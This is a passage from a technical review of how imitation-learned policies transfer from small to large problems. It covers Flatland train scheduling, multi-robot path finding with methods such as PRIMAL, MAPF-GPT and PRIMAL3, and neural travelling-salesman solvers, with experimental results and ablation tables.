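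With these changes, the program brought all 3,256 trains in one test to their destinations in 704 seconds, including simulator time. It took 15 minutes to reach the score that the best learned entry had reached in eight hours. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) later extended the program to trains with different speeds and time windows, and it won the next competition too.

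Optimal search is limited to small networks, but the solver that Mohanty and colleagues imitated probably was not. It came from the 2019 competition, where the largest test had 250 trains, so it had probably already run with that many, although its demonstrations contained only five. Li and colleagues gather from presentations that the top three teams that year all used prioritised planning. Anyone who wants a learner for 250 trains could record such a solver at that size instead of relying on transfer from five.

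### What a copy would still have to overcome

Computing time is one reason to copy a solver. Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026), in *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, point out two others: solvers assume a view of the whole system and require a lot of expert design. They trained policies with only local observations to imitate a global solver, then improved them by RL with a world model, which is a learned simulation of how the environment responds to actions. On difficult Flatland problems, the resulting policies did up to 23% better than MAMBA, an RL method that also uses a world model. The comparison supports starting from imitation, but it does not test transfer from small networks to large ones.

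Li and colleagues doubt that local observations are enough in dense traffic. In one of their examples, a train reaches a switch where taking the southern track leads to a deadlock, while taking the northern track allows every train to get through. To choose correctly, the train has to consider the planned routes of the others, some of which may be far away. Two trains could therefore have identical tree observations but need opposite actions, as in the imitation gap described earlier. Li and colleagues add that the number of situations that can lead to a deadlock grows faster than the density of trains, so a policy trained on five trains would have seen few of them.

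Large networks can also produce situations that hardly matter on small ones. Li and colleagues describe a traffic jam in which trains form a closed loop, so that none can move unless all move at once. Suppose each train breaks down with probability 1/250 per step and then stands still for 35 steps on average. Each train can then move about 87.7% of the time. The probability that all of them can move at a given step is 0.877⁵, or about 52%, for a loop of five trains, but only about 0.14% for a loop of 50. Waiting briefly makes sense in the small loop, but a policy that has learned this may wait almost indefinitely in the large one. Even the winning solver had no good way to route trains around such jams. It reduced them mainly by letting fewer trains onto the network at once.

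### Later tests with more trains than in training

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM*, tested a learned policy with more trains than it was trained on. They used RL without an expert, and a network in which each train can also use the observations of all the others. With a policy trained on 50 trains, 94% of trains arrived when there were seven, and 86% when there were 50. On five groups of maps with 80 trains, only 49% to 53% arrived. After further training with 80 trains, the same network got 63% to 74% of them to arrive, which suggests that the original policy had lost a good deal of performance by moving to a larger problem.

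Crowding alone does not explain the loss. The original policy brought only 53% of trains to their destinations on the largest of the 80-train maps, which had 22 trains per thousand cells, compared with about 48 on the 50-train test maps. These largest maps also had longer journeys and 17 cities instead of three, so the structure of the rail network had changed. In another comparison, the map size stayed at 150 by 150 cells, and a policy trained with 200 trains brought 57% of them to their destinations, but only 35% when there were 400.

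The learned policy was not especially fast either. The average running time rose from seven seconds with seven trains to 2,330 seconds with 425. Choosing an action may take little computation for each train, but the program also has to build every train's observation and run the simulator.

*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of imitation itself. The expert was a planner that tried out possible actions in the simulator within a fixed computing budget. The researchers trained policies by behavioural cloning on the planner's actions, leaving out trains that never arrived. The improved policies then guided the planner in the next round. One policy decided when each train should depart, and another chose its route once it was moving. The routing policy trained with up to 15 trains, and training stopped once more than half of them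 arrived. The departure policy trained with 10, 20 and 50 trains.

In tests with 80 trains, about half arrived, and on average no more than four were in a deadlock. Castagna and colleagues report that more trains arrived under heavy traffic than with any other method they compared, including the prioritised planning used by the winners of the 2020 competition. That comparison needs some caution, because in the first round of that competition the winning program brought every train to its destination, including in tests with 80 trains on even smaller maps. A tighter time limit may explain the difference, since Castagna and colleagues say their short episodes leave many delayed trains too little time to arrive.

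The tests used far more trains than the routing policy had trained with, but the maps stayed at about 30 by 30 cells, so the result is about transfer to denser traffic, not to larger networks. The comparison also doesn't include a routing policy trained with 80 trains, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from training on small problems.

Castagna and colleagues tested the routing policy with a greedy rule in place of the learned departure policy. With up to 10 trains, this worked as well as the full system. In denser traffic, deadlocks became about as common as when both departures and routes followed greedy rules. The routing policy therefore depended on the departure policy to keep traffic manageable, and the departure policy had trained with up to 50 trains.

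The leading learned entries in 2020 also limited how many trains were on the map at once. JBR_HSE trained a classifier to predict whether each train would arrive, and at first let a train depart only if the predicted probability exceeded 92%. Holding trains back makes a crowded network more like the ones a policy was trained on, which reduces covariate shift, but it also leaves track unused and makes trains late or cancelled. In the 80-train tests by Castagna and colleagues, far more trains failed to arrive because they left too late or never left than because of deadlocks.

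## Many robots finding paths on shared maps

In multi-agent path finding, robots share a map, usually a grid, and each has its own start and goal. At every time step, a robot moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or waits. Two robots may not be in the same cell at the same time, and neighbours may not swap places. A solution brings every robot to its goal and is usually measured by the total number of time steps the robots need to get there. Unlike a train in Flatland, a robot can turn round anywhere, so it can recover from most mistakes. But it normally stays on the map after arriving and may block others.

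A planner that treats all the robots as one system quickly becomes slow as robots are added. If one robot has five possible actions at each step, ten robots have nearly ten million joint actions, and a hundred have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. On a map with 300 free cells, one robot can be in 300 places, while ten robots can be arranged in about 5 × 10²⁴ ways. Planning for each robot separately avoids this growth, but it can miss solutions in which one robot must first make way for another. Finding an optimal solution is NP-hard.

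### PRIMAL: half imitation, half trial and error

In *PRIMAL*, Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018) trained one policy that every robot runs independently. Their expert was ODrM*, a planner that knows the whole map. It first finds a path for each robot alone and follows these paths until two robots collide. It then plans jointly for just the robots involved, and only around the collision. This saves a lot of work when collisions are rare, but in a crowd, fixing one collision tends to cause others, and the groups that need joint planning grow.

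A robot running PRIMAL observes only the obstacles, other robots and those robots' goals in the 10-by-10 area around it, plus its own goal if that is inside the area. It also receives the direction and straight-line distance to its goal. Each training episode is randomly assigned to imitation or RL. In an imitation episode, ODrM* controls all the robots and the network learns from its actions by behavioural cloning. In an RL episode, the robots follow their own policy. A robot loses 0.3 points for each move, 0.5 for waiting away from its goal and 2 for a collision, while the robots gain 20 when all of them are on their goals at once. A robot also loses 2 points if it rests on its goal while seriously delaying another, because robots in earlier versions had learned never to leave their goals.

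Training always used eight robots, in square worlds with sides of 10, 40 or 70 cells. Without imitation, the policy learned far more slowly and ended up clearly worse. Varying the share of imitation episodes between 10% and 50% made little difference.

Sartoretti and colleagues then tested teams of 4 to 1,024 robots. A run counted as a success only if every robot reached its goal. ODrM* had 60 seconds to find a plan, and an optimal planner had 300 seconds. PRIMAL had 256 to 512 time steps, depending on the size of the world.

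| World | Planners that knew the whole map | PRIMAL |
|---|---|---|
| 160 by 160 cells, no obstacles | Struggled beyond about 100 robots | Near-perfect success with up to 1,024 robots |
| Medium-sized, few obstacles | Managed a few hundred robots, did poorly with 512 | Declined earlier, but still above 60% with 512 robots |
| Small, many obstacles | ODrM* managed up to 64 robots | Struggled beyond 8 robots |

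The test with 1,024 robots was closer to the training conditions than the team size implies, because the robots filled only 4% of the cells, whereas eight robots in the smallest training world filled 8%. PRIMAL did worse as more robots came into a robot's view, which Sartoretti and colleagues attribute to the constant team size in training. Its paths were also sometimes more than twice as long as the planners', although the planners were allowed some moves that PRIMAL was not.

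PRIMAL's local view did not by itself make its policy independent of map size, because the policy also received the distance to the goal, which can grow with the map. In worlds of 80 cells or more, PRIMAL at first performed extremely poorly, apparently because this distance could be larger than any in training. Sartoretti and colleagues capped the distance input at 75, and success improved drastically. The results for the 160-cell world include the cap.

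### LaCAM, a much faster expert

The planners that PRIMAL outperformed on large, open maps looked for optimal or nearly optimal solutions. LaCAM, which Okumura introduced in 2023, first looks for any solution at all. It builds on PIBT, a simpler method that plans a single step (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025, *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*).

In PIBT, each robot ranks its possible moves by the remaining distance to its goal, and the robots choose in order of priority. If another robot occupies the chosen cell, that robot temporarily takes on the first robot's priority and tries to move out of the way. If it cannot, the first robot tries its next choice. PIBT is very fast, but it plans only one step ahead, so robots can block each other permanently. LaCAM adds a search over arrangements of the whole team, using PIBT to generate one next arrangement at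 a time instead of listing them all. When the search returns to an arrangement, it fixes the next positions of certain robots so that PIBT has to produce a new arrangement. LaCAM will eventually find a solution if there is one, and later versions, including LaCAM3, use any time left to improve it.

LaCAM's limits as an expert therefore differ from those of ODrM*. It can handle large teams, but it needs the whole map and every robot's position, and the solutions it finds quickly may be far from optimal.

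### MAPF-GPT: imitation alone

Because LaCAM is such a fast expert, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues could do without RL in *MAPF-GPT* (2024). They gave LaCAM ten seconds for each of 3.75 million small problems, with 16, 24 or 32 robots on mazes and randomly generated maps of 17 to 21 cells a side. They then took a billion observation-action pairs from its solutions and used them to train networks of three sizes by behavioural cloning.

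Each robot observes an 11-by-11 area and up to 12 other robots in it. For each free cell in this area, the input gives how much closer the cell is to the goal than the robot's current position is, measured along the shortest route on the whole map. For the robot and each neighbour, the input also contains the position, goal, last five moves and "greedy action", which is the next step along that robot's shortest path. As with Flatland's tree observation, the network has only a local view, but preparing its input requires the complete map.

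The table gives the success rates of the medium-sized network, and those of versions trained without one of these inputs.

| Test maps | Robots | All inputs | No distances | No greedy actions | No past moves | No goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 17–21 cells a side | 8–64 | 97.6% | 25.8% | 97.0% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Mazes, 17–21 cells a side | 8–64 | 74.6% | 15.1% | 37.6% | 85.8% | 71.6% |
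| Warehouse, 33 by 46 | 32–192 | 94.1% | 11.5% | 87.7% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| City maps, 64 by 64 | 64–256 | 82.0% | 10.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% | 88.4% |
| Puzzles, 5 by 5 | 2–4 | 94.0% | 52.5% | 92.7% | 91.5% | 92.7% |

The network did better on warehouse and city maps, which it had never trained on, than on new mazes of the size and type it had trained on. Andreychuk and colleagues argue that crowding, not map size, matters for a policy of this kind. Their results fit this, but the large maps were hardly more crowded than the training maps. Robots filled 4% to 11% of the cells in training, at most 6% in the cities and at most 13% in the warehouse. The most crowded tests were on the small maps, where 64 robots filled 15% to 22% of the cells.

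The columns with missing inputs show two of the problems discussed earlier. Removing past moves from the input raised success in mazes by 11 points, which looks like a mild case of overfitting to the expert. LaCAM does not use past moves when it plans, but they may well help to predict its next action, as the brake lamp helped to predict the driver's. Removing goals raised success in cities by 6 points. Andreychuk and colleagues suggest that exact goals matter less on large maps, where most conflicts occur on the way. Another possible reason is that the input caps coordinates at 20 cells, so a goal 50 cells away looks like one 20 cells away, which could not happen on the training maps.

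The largest network did better than two earlier learned policies, DCC and SCRIMP, on the random maps and mazes. It matched SCRIMP in the cities, but SCRIMP, which combines RL with imitation and lets robots communicate, did better in the warehouse with more than 128 robots. LaCAM was still the better planner. In puzzles with four robots, the largest network succeeded 99% of the time, but its solutions took twice as many steps as LaCAM's (66 against 33).

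Transfer to a different task was less successful. In the "lifelong" version of the problem, which PRIMAL2 (Damani et al., 2021) addressed, a robot receives a new goal whenever it reaches the old one. Without further training, the medium-sized network reached 1.1 goals per step in the warehouse, compared with 2.4 for a conventional planner and 2.7 for Follower, another learned policy. Training on demonstrations of the new task raised this only to 1.3.

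### Asking the expert where the learner does badly

The training data for a policy trained only on LaCAM's solutions contains few of the traffic jams that the policy's own mistakes create. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025) introduces delta data generation, a method for querying the expert selectively.

The learner first tries to solve a new problem with 32 robots. For every 16th step of the attempt, LaCAM spends up to two seconds planning from the robots' positions at that step and records the remaining cost. This cost falls between checkpoints if the learner is making progress and rises, say from 300 to 340, if it has made the situation worse. The method finds the largest rise and, if it exceeds 3, goes back to the checkpoint just before it. LaCAM then gets ten seconds to plan from there, and the first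 32 steps of its plan join the training data. A quarter of each training batch comes from these corrections and the rest from the original demonstrations, so that the network retains what it learned earlier.

After this training, the smallest network, with 2 million parameters, did as well as the original 85-million-parameter network on random maps and cities, and better in mazes and the warehouse. The gain in the warehouse is encouraging for transfer, because the warehouse is a larger map of another type and all the corrections came from small mazes and random maps.

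Ordinary DAgger did worse than continuing to train on the original data. Andreychuk and colleagues suspect that robots stuck in a jam need a whole sequence of correct moves, while DAgger records only the first. But their comparison put DAgger at a disadvantage. To save time, they gave its expert two seconds instead of ten, and each query produced 32 examples instead of up to 1,024.

The improved policy was also tested on an empty map of 2,048 by 2,048 cells, where it solved a problem with 524,288 robots in 128 steps. With 1,048,576 robots, 99.9% were at their goals when the run ended after 512 steps, and about a thousand were not. That run took just over 24 hours on one machine, or nearly three minutes per step.

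This is the largest team in any of these studies, but the map had no obstacles and every goal was within 64 cells of the start. A robot on such a map meets much the same situations whether there are ten thousand others or a million, since most of them are too far away to matter. The test therefore nearly meets the locality condition by design. It shows that computation grows only in proportion to the number of robots, and that the policy can handle dense traffic in open space, where robots filled a quarter of the cells. It does not show whether the policy would work in large buildings or street networks.

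### What a robot cannot learn from its surroundings

Avoiding the next collision is a local problem on a map of any size. Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* that a robot can collide at the next step only with a robot in one of the 12 nearest cells.

Deciding whether to enter a corridor, by contrast, can depend on robots that are out of view. Suppose two robots enter opposite ends of a corridor that is 20 cells long and one robot wide. If they can see five cells ahead, they notice each other only when both are well inside, and one has to back out. LaCAM would have made one of them wait at the entrance, but a learner with a local view cannot tell when to copy that wait. This is the imitation gap again, and it is larger on maps with longer corridors.

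The distances in MAPF-GPT's input do not solve this problem, because they take account of walls but not of other robots. They still matter a lot. In the table, removing them cut success in the cities from 82% to 10%. The network apparently still received the greedy action, which is the next step on the shortest route, but not how much longer the route would be if the robot stepped aside or went another way. Removing the greedy actions made the biggest difference in mazes, where success fell by half. A robot's own greedy action can be worked out from the distances, so the loss probably came from no longer having its neighbours' greedy actions, which show where they are heading.

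Vyaltsev and colleagues let robots share such information by exchanging four rounds of messages before each action, with up to 12 neighbours within five cells. The messages are lists of numbers with no preset meaning. The network is trained only to predict the expert's actions, so training adjusts the messages to help their recipients make those predictions. The first round's messages are all identical, so only the other three rounds can pass information from robot to robot, over a total distance of up to about 15 cells.

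With four rounds, the network did at least as well as every learned rival, including both versions of MAPF-GPT, on all four types of map. Messages mattered most in crowded mazes. With 8 robots, the network solved 96% of the mazes without messages from other robots. With 64 robots, it solved 6% without them, 58% when each robot received messages from 3 neighbours and 87% when each received them from 12. These figures probably overstate the benefit of messages, because the network had trained with messages from up to 12 neighbours and had not learned to manage without them.

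Communication extends a robot's knowledge by only a fixed distance. Vyaltsev and colleagues report that, on maps of 256 by 256 cells with obstacles on 20% of the cells, their policy brought 5,000 robots to their goals in 559 steps. With obstacles on 30%, it brought 1,000 robots to their goals in 532 steps but failed with 2,000, even after 2,048 steps. These appear to be single runs, but the policy also failed at 30% with teams of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000.

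The density of robots cannot explain the failure, because 2,000 robots fill only 3% of such a map, and the same policy solved 98% of problems on small random maps where robots filled 15% to 22% of the cells. More obstacles leave fewer and narrower passages, and on a large map many robots with distant goals may need the same ones. Density is therefore a poor guide to how much robots get in each other's way, so the claim that only crowding matters needs qualifying.

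### More robots, or more crowded robots

A larger team can have a lower success rate even if the policy has not become worse. If each of N robots independently fails to arrive with probability ε, the whole team succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^N, which falls as N grows. Small risks compound in the same way over the steps of a long task.

He, Duhan and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *PRIMAL3* to analyse HMAGAT, an earlier policy trained by imitation. They tested it with 1,000 to 10,000 robots, enlarging the map each time so that robots always filled about 20% of the cells and obstacles another 20%. HMAGAT's success rate fell from 83.5% to 25%, close to the 86% and 23% that a constant failure rate of about 0.015% per robot would give. Each robot was therefore about as reliable in the largest team as in the smallest. The local behaviour had carried over well, and the success rate fell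 because there were ten times as many robots that could fail. He and colleagues note that real failures need not be independent, so the formula is only a rough guide.

The paper's own policy, PRIMAL3, solved 95% to 99% of the same problems, including 95% with 10,000 robots. It also completed single runs with 50,000 and 100,000 robots. It had trained with at most 14 robots, on maps of 10 to 30 cells on each side.

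The results are different when the number of robots rises on a map of fixed size. On mazes of 32 by 32 cells, PRIMAL3 solved 93.5% of problems with 64 robots but only about half with 128, although nearly all the robots still reached their goals. On random maps of the same size, where obstacles are easier to go around, it solved 95% with 200 robots and 92% with 300. The original MAPF-GPT did much worse on these random maps when there were more than 100 robots. A hundred robots fill about 10% of such a map, which is close to the most crowded conditions in its training. At about that density, its 11-by-11 view also begins to contain more than the 12 neighbours that its input can describe.

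PRIMAL3 is only partly a local policy. A program first analyses the whole map and gives each robot information about dead ends and cells that would split the map in two if blocked. It also plans a shortest path for each robot, finds where these paths overlap and connects each robot with others whose paths conflict with its own or run in the same direction. Two robots heading for the same corridor can therefore get information about each other before they meet.

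### What the network adds and what other programs add

PRIMAL3 learned from LaCAM3 in a more targeted way than the original PRIMAL did from ODrM*. Training begins with RL alone. LaCAM3 then plans from situations the learner reaches by itself, and takes over robots whose policy has no clear preference among the five actions. The threshold for a clear preference corresponds to giving one action 90% and each of the others 2.5%. Late in an episode, LaCAM3 guides all robots that have not arrived. The network also trains to predict the actions LaCAM3 chooses.

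After training, the system no longer uses LaCAM3, but PIBT still checks every step. The network ranks the possible actions for each robot, and PIBT turns these rankings into moves that do not collide. He and colleagues made PIBT track how long each robot has been under way, so that robots that have waited long get priority. They then removed one part of the system after another and measured success on the mazes with 64 robots.

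| Version of PRIMAL3 | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 93.5% |
| Standard PIBT instead of the modified one | 88.0% |
| Also without LaCAM3 in training (RL only) | 77.0% |
| Also without communication between robots | 48.0% |
| Also without information from the map analysis | 23.5% |

On this evidence, learning from the expert adds 11 points, considerably less than communication or the map analysis, although the order in which parts were removed may affect the figures. He and colleagues describe no version without PIBT, so the table cannot show how the network would perform unaided. Their comparison with other methods also omits PIBT without the network, using its usual ranking by distance, a baseline that would show what the network contributes.

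Vyaltsev and colleagues tested the effect of such repair. Their main experiments didn't use it, and the simulator just made a robot wait if its move would cause a collision. When they added PIBT to five learned policies, most improved, but their ranking changed. On random maps, the large MAPF-GPT now solved the most problems, and HMAGAT solved the fewest, but its solutions were the most efficient. MAPF-GPT got worse in mazes with few robots. They suggest this is because its input includes past moves. When PIBT overrides an action, the record of moves no longer resembles those in training, so the repair can itself cause covariate shift.

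Jain and colleagues put a learned policy inside LaCAM's search. Their network, MAGAT+, uses graph attention, which lets each robot weigh its neighbours' messages by relevance. They first trained it on LaCAM3's solutions to 21,000 small problems, with maps and team sizes like those for MAPF-GPT. They then trained it for a few more hours on 1,000 problems with 32 to 80 robots, on the map where they would use it.

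In the combined system, LaGAT, PIBT ranks moves by the network's predictions instead of by distance, and LaCAM searches as before. If the network leaves a robot stuck, the search backtracks and ranks that robot's moves by distance. LaCAM is therefore still guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, while the network helps robots plan more than one step ahead. Jain and colleagues report that on crowded maps LaGAT finds better solutions than LaCAM3 within real-time limits. An earlier attempt at the same combination, by Veerapaneni and colleagues in 2024, did not outperform LaCAM.

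A learner can thus help improve on the expert it copied. This is consistent with the limit on imitation discussed at the beginning, because the network does not beat LaCAM3 on its own. It helps a search that has little time because it was trained on demonstrations that took longer to compute. LaGAT is weaker evidence for transfer from small problems to large ones, since its final training used the target map and larger teams. That was possible because the expert could solve those problems too.

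### Why copy a planner that is already fast?

LaCAM has largely removed the original justification for PRIMAL, which was that planners could not cope with more than a few hundred robots. In tests by He and colleagues, conventional planners had 30 seconds per problem. One of them, LNS2, solved every random map with up to 300 robots, and both LNS2 and LaCAM3 coped with more robots in mazes than any learned policy. Jain and colleagues write that the leading planners outperform learned policies "across all aspects, including scalability". Anyone who wants demonstrations with several hundred robots can therefore record them from a planner, as with the solver for Flatland.

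Supporters of learned policies now stress other advantages. He and colleagues argue that a plan for the whole team may take considerable work to revise when a robot is delayed or the map changes, whereas a policy responds to the current situation. Robots could also choose their own moves without a central computer. However, the strongest systems do not fully achieve this independence. PRIMAL3 needs the whole map, everyone's planned paths and a central round of PIBT at every step. PIBT on its own also responds to the current situation. A fair test would delay robots at random and compare the policy with both PIBT and a planner that keeps replanning, but none of the main comparisons here does this.

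The more promising reason to use imitation is to find better solutions. LaCAM can direct a large team quickly but not optimally, and optimal planners can still only handle much smaller problems. Training on an optimal planner's solutions for small maps might produce a policy, or a ranking for use inside a search like LaGAT's, that finds better paths for large teams than LaCAM does. Andreychuk and colleagues say it is unclear how well MAPF-GPT could imitate an optimal planner. Any learner would also face the corridor problem, because an optimal plan may require a robot to wait for another that is still far outside its view.

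## Delivery routes and integer programs

A program that builds a delivery tour stop by stop cannot undo a bad choice, whereas robots on a shared map usually can. If the tour skips a customer along the way, the vehicle has to come back later, and the detour stays in the finished tour. In integer programming, by contrast, the learner only guides an exact solver. Bad guidance makes the solver slower, but if the solver finishes, its answer is still the best possible one.

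### Copying optimal tours

The travelling-salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city on a map once. Concorde, an exact solver, can find optimal tours for maps with tens of thousands of cities, but the largest map it has solved, with 109,399 cities, took 7.5 months.

Networks copy a solver's tours in two main ways. A constructive network chooses one city after another, so it is a policy in the usual sense. A heatmap network estimates how likely the optimal tour is to go directly from one city to another, for all pairs at once. A separate procedure then assembles a tour from these estimates.

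Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*, tested both kinds on maps of 10 to 200 cities. Most of their networks learned from 1.28 million maps of 20 to 50 cities that Concorde had solved. They compared the networks with furthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly takes the city furthest from the tour so far and inserts it where it adds the least length. On maps of 200 cities, the rule beat the networks trained on 20 cities, on 50 cities, and on a mix of sizes from 20 to 50. Only a network trained on 100 cities beat the rule, and that network did badly on very small maps.

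Training on a mixture of sizes is a common remedy for overfitting to one size, but here it did no better on larger maps than training on 50 cities alone. Joshi and colleagues also trained a network directly on large maps, using RL on 12.8 million maps of 200 cities. This took 500 hours, and the network did worse than both furthest insertion and an identical network trained only on maps of 20 to 50 cities. With that amount of computing, transfer from small maps was the better choice, although neither network performed well.

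When each network simply took its most probable next city, those trained by RL produced shorter tours than the imitators, both at the training sizes and on larger maps. *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019) had already found that RL generalised better to larger maps. The imitators did better with beam search, which keeps many promising partial tours (here 128) and returns the shortest result. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the imitators' training, in which they always continue from the solver's partial tour, never from their own, and end up less certain of each choice. That uncertainty leads to worse tours when a network must commit to one city at a time, but it gives a search more alternatives to explore. The imitators also stopped improving after enough passes through their solved maps, whereas RL could continue with an endless supply of new, unsolved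 ones.

### Why a larger map looks unfamiliar

Part of the difficulty is a change of scale. Suppose n cities lie evenly scattered at random in a square with sides of length 1, the usual test map. A circle of radius r around one city contains about nπr² others on average, so the probability that it contains none is about e^(−nπr²), ignoring the edges of the square. The mean distance to the nearest city is then

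∫ e^(−nπr²) dr = 1/(2√n), with r running from 0 to infinity.

This gives 0.05 for 100 cities and 0.005 for 10,000. The networks receive coordinates and distances as input. On a map of 100 cities, only about one city in 130 has a neighbour within 0.005, so a network training on such maps rarely has to distinguish a distance of 0.004 from one of 0.006. On a map of 10,000 cities, it has to do so at almost every stop.

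No single change of scale restores both the distances between neighbours and the range of coordinates seen in training. Magnifying the large map ten times would bring those distances back to 0.05, but the map would then be 10 units wide, and most coordinates would be larger than any in training. A square of the large map containing about 100 of the 10,000 cities does resemble a training map when magnified until its sides have length 1.

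The number of neighbours changes too. If the network links every city to every other, each city combines information from 9,999 others instead of 99. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, networks that summed this information did worse on larger maps than networks that ignored the links. Taking the average or the maximum worked better. This fits the theory of size generalisation for graph networks described earlier, in which a change in the number of neighbours caused most of the error.

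Linking each city to the nearest 20% of cities gave better results on large maps than linking it to all of them, even though the number of neighbours then grows with the map. Linking each city to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours gave no improvement. Joshi and colleagues chose the 20% rule so that information needs the same number of layers to cross a map of any size. This seems to matter more than keeping the number of neighbours constant, because a tour has to fit together across the whole map.

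### Three repairs

At every step, the 2023 routing networks BQ-NCO and LEHD treat the rest of the tour as a new problem, which is to find the shortest path from the current city through all unvisited cities and back to the start. They analyse just these cities again instead of relying on an initial analysis of the full map. Any stretch of an optimal tour is itself the shortest path between its ends through the cities on it, so one demonstration of an optimal tour of 100 cities also provides examples of every smaller size.

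A second fix is to split the map. Joshi and colleagues describe a method by Fu and colleagues (2021) that divides a large map into pieces with as many cities as the training maps, uses the network to make a heatmap for each piece, and merges the results. A search then builds the tour. GLOP (2024) also splits a large problem into small ones, but learns from tour length instead of a solver's tours. Splitting avoids the change of scale, but a single piece doesn't show how the best tour passes through neighbouring pieces.

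The third repair is to continue training at the larger size, as Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026) do in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*. Their system, ResizeCO, first learns to imitate a solver on small maps. The program hides a random part of the solver's tour, and the network learns to predict the missing connections. At this stage the network is a diffusion model, which learns to restore damaged examples.

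Training then moves to large maps without solutions. The network makes a heatmap, and the program samples a group of tours from it, building each one city by city. It shortens the tours with 2-opt, a local search that removes two connections and reconnects the ends the other way if that makes the tour shorter. It then scores each tour by how many standard deviations its length is below the group's mean. If four tours have lengths of 23.3, 23.4, 23.5 and 23.8, the mean is 23.5 and the standard deviation 0.19, so their scores are about 1.1, 0.5, 0 and −1.6. Training makes the choices behind the first two tours more likely and those behind the last less likely. This step doesn't need an expert because a tour's length is easy to measure at any size.

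Davidovitch and colleagues compared ResizeCO with the earlier methods, including two other diffusion solvers, DIFUSCO and MaskCO, that run on larger maps without further training. The percentages in the table are optimality gaps on evenly scattered cities. For 10,000 cities, the gaps are relative to tours that the conventional program LKH-3 found in long runs.

| Method | Training | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
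|---|---|---|---|---|
| BQ-NCO | Solved maps of 100 cities | 1.2% | 2.3% | 24% |
| LEHD | Solved maps of 100 cities | 1.5% | 3.1% | 27% |
| DIFUSCO | Solved maps of 100 cities | 3.3% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| MaskCO, fast setting | Solved maps of 100 cities | 4.0% | 8.1% | 362% |
| GLOP | RL, with large maps split up | 3.2% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| ResizeCO, one tour per map | Solved maps of 100 cities, then RL at the test size | 0.3% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
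| LKH-3, one trial | None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Re-solving the remaining problem works well up to ten times the training size and then fails. At 10,000 cities, BQ-NCO's tours average 89.1 in length, 24% longer than the reference of 71.8. Random insertion, the simple rule discussed at the beginning, had a gap of only 14% on maps of this kind. Each step also takes longer when more cities remain, and LEHD needed 2.8 hours for 16 maps.

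MaskCO's failure is more extreme. When trained on maps of 100 cities, it produces tours of 10,000 cities that are more than four times as long as the reference, even after some 2-opt. When it was trained on maps of 500 or 1,000 cities, the gap at 10,000 was only 5.5% or 5.3%, respectively. MaskCO therefore transferred well to maps twenty times larger than those it was trained on, but not to maps a hundred times larger. No test at 500 or 1,000 cities would have revealed this failure.

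Davidovitch and colleagues offer a partial explanation. MaskCO uses a transformer, a network that processes each city using information from all the others and learns how much weight to give each. They trained such a network on 100 cities, and it gave most weight to nearby ones, but this preference disappeared when the network was applied to 1,000 cities. They therefore added a component to ResizeCO that calculates the weights from each city's nearest neighbours, and the preference remained at 1,000 cities. Without that component, ResizeCO's gap at 1,000 cities rose from 0.8% to 2.4%.

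The layout of the cities matters as well as their number. A version of ResizeCO that began with 1,000-city maps had a gap of 5.4% on real maps with about 12,000 to 14,000 cities, compared with 1.9% at the same setting on 10,000 evenly scattered cities.

### How much of the result is search

Nearly all these systems use search to improve their tours after the network has run. Searches such as 2-opt work on maps of any size and can remove many of the network's mistakes, so a good final tour doesn't prove that the network has generalised. Joshi and colleagues limited the search in their tests for this reason.

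Xia and colleagues (2024) studied solvers in which a heatmap guides a tree search. They found that a simple formula based on distance could guide the search better than heatmaps from complex neural networks. They attribute some of the results reported for large maps to the search rather than to the learned part.

Davidovitch and colleagues do not reply to this criticism directly, but they removed one part of ResizeCO at a time. The column headings in the next table give the sizes of the solved training maps and the test maps.

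| Version of ResizeCO | 100 → 500 | 100 → 1,000 | 500 → 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.33% | 0.81% | 0.21% |
| Without RL at the larger size | 2.71% | 3.23% | 0.77% |
| Without the start from small solved maps | 2.29% | 2.67% | 2.75% |
| Without the strongest search | 0.46% | 1.29% | 0.28% |

The "strongest search" considers exchanges of up to five connections at once, and the version without it presumably still uses 2-opt. Both kinds of training contribute, since removing either increases the gap much more than weakening the search does. This is also a rare comparison, under the same conditions, of imitation on small problems, RL on large ones and the two combined. For a tenfold increase in size, RL alone was slightly better than imitation alone, and the combination had less than a third of the gap of either. The table doesn't include the strongest search with a heatmap made without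 learning, the comparison Xia and colleagues would ask for.

LKH-3 is a harder comparison because it involves no learning. With 500 or 1,000 cities, ResizeCO is faster than a single trial of LKH-3 but less accurate. With 10,000 cities, ResizeCO took 43 seconds for the 16 test maps, while LKH-3 took 5.6 minutes but had a far smaller gap. But ResizeCO ran on a graphics processor (GPU) and LKH-3 on one core of an ordinary processor. One trial of LKH-3 takes about 21 seconds per map, so 16 cores could finish all 16 maps in about that time.

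The same figures suggest that an expert may be available at this size. Davidovitch and colleagues trained on 6,400 maps of 10,000 cities and argue that labelling large maps may take too much computation. LKH-3 takes 21 seconds per map, so it could label all 6,400 in about 37 hours on one core, with tours within about 0.1% of the reference. As with Flatland and LaCAM, the expert may be too slow only when the solutions must be optimal.

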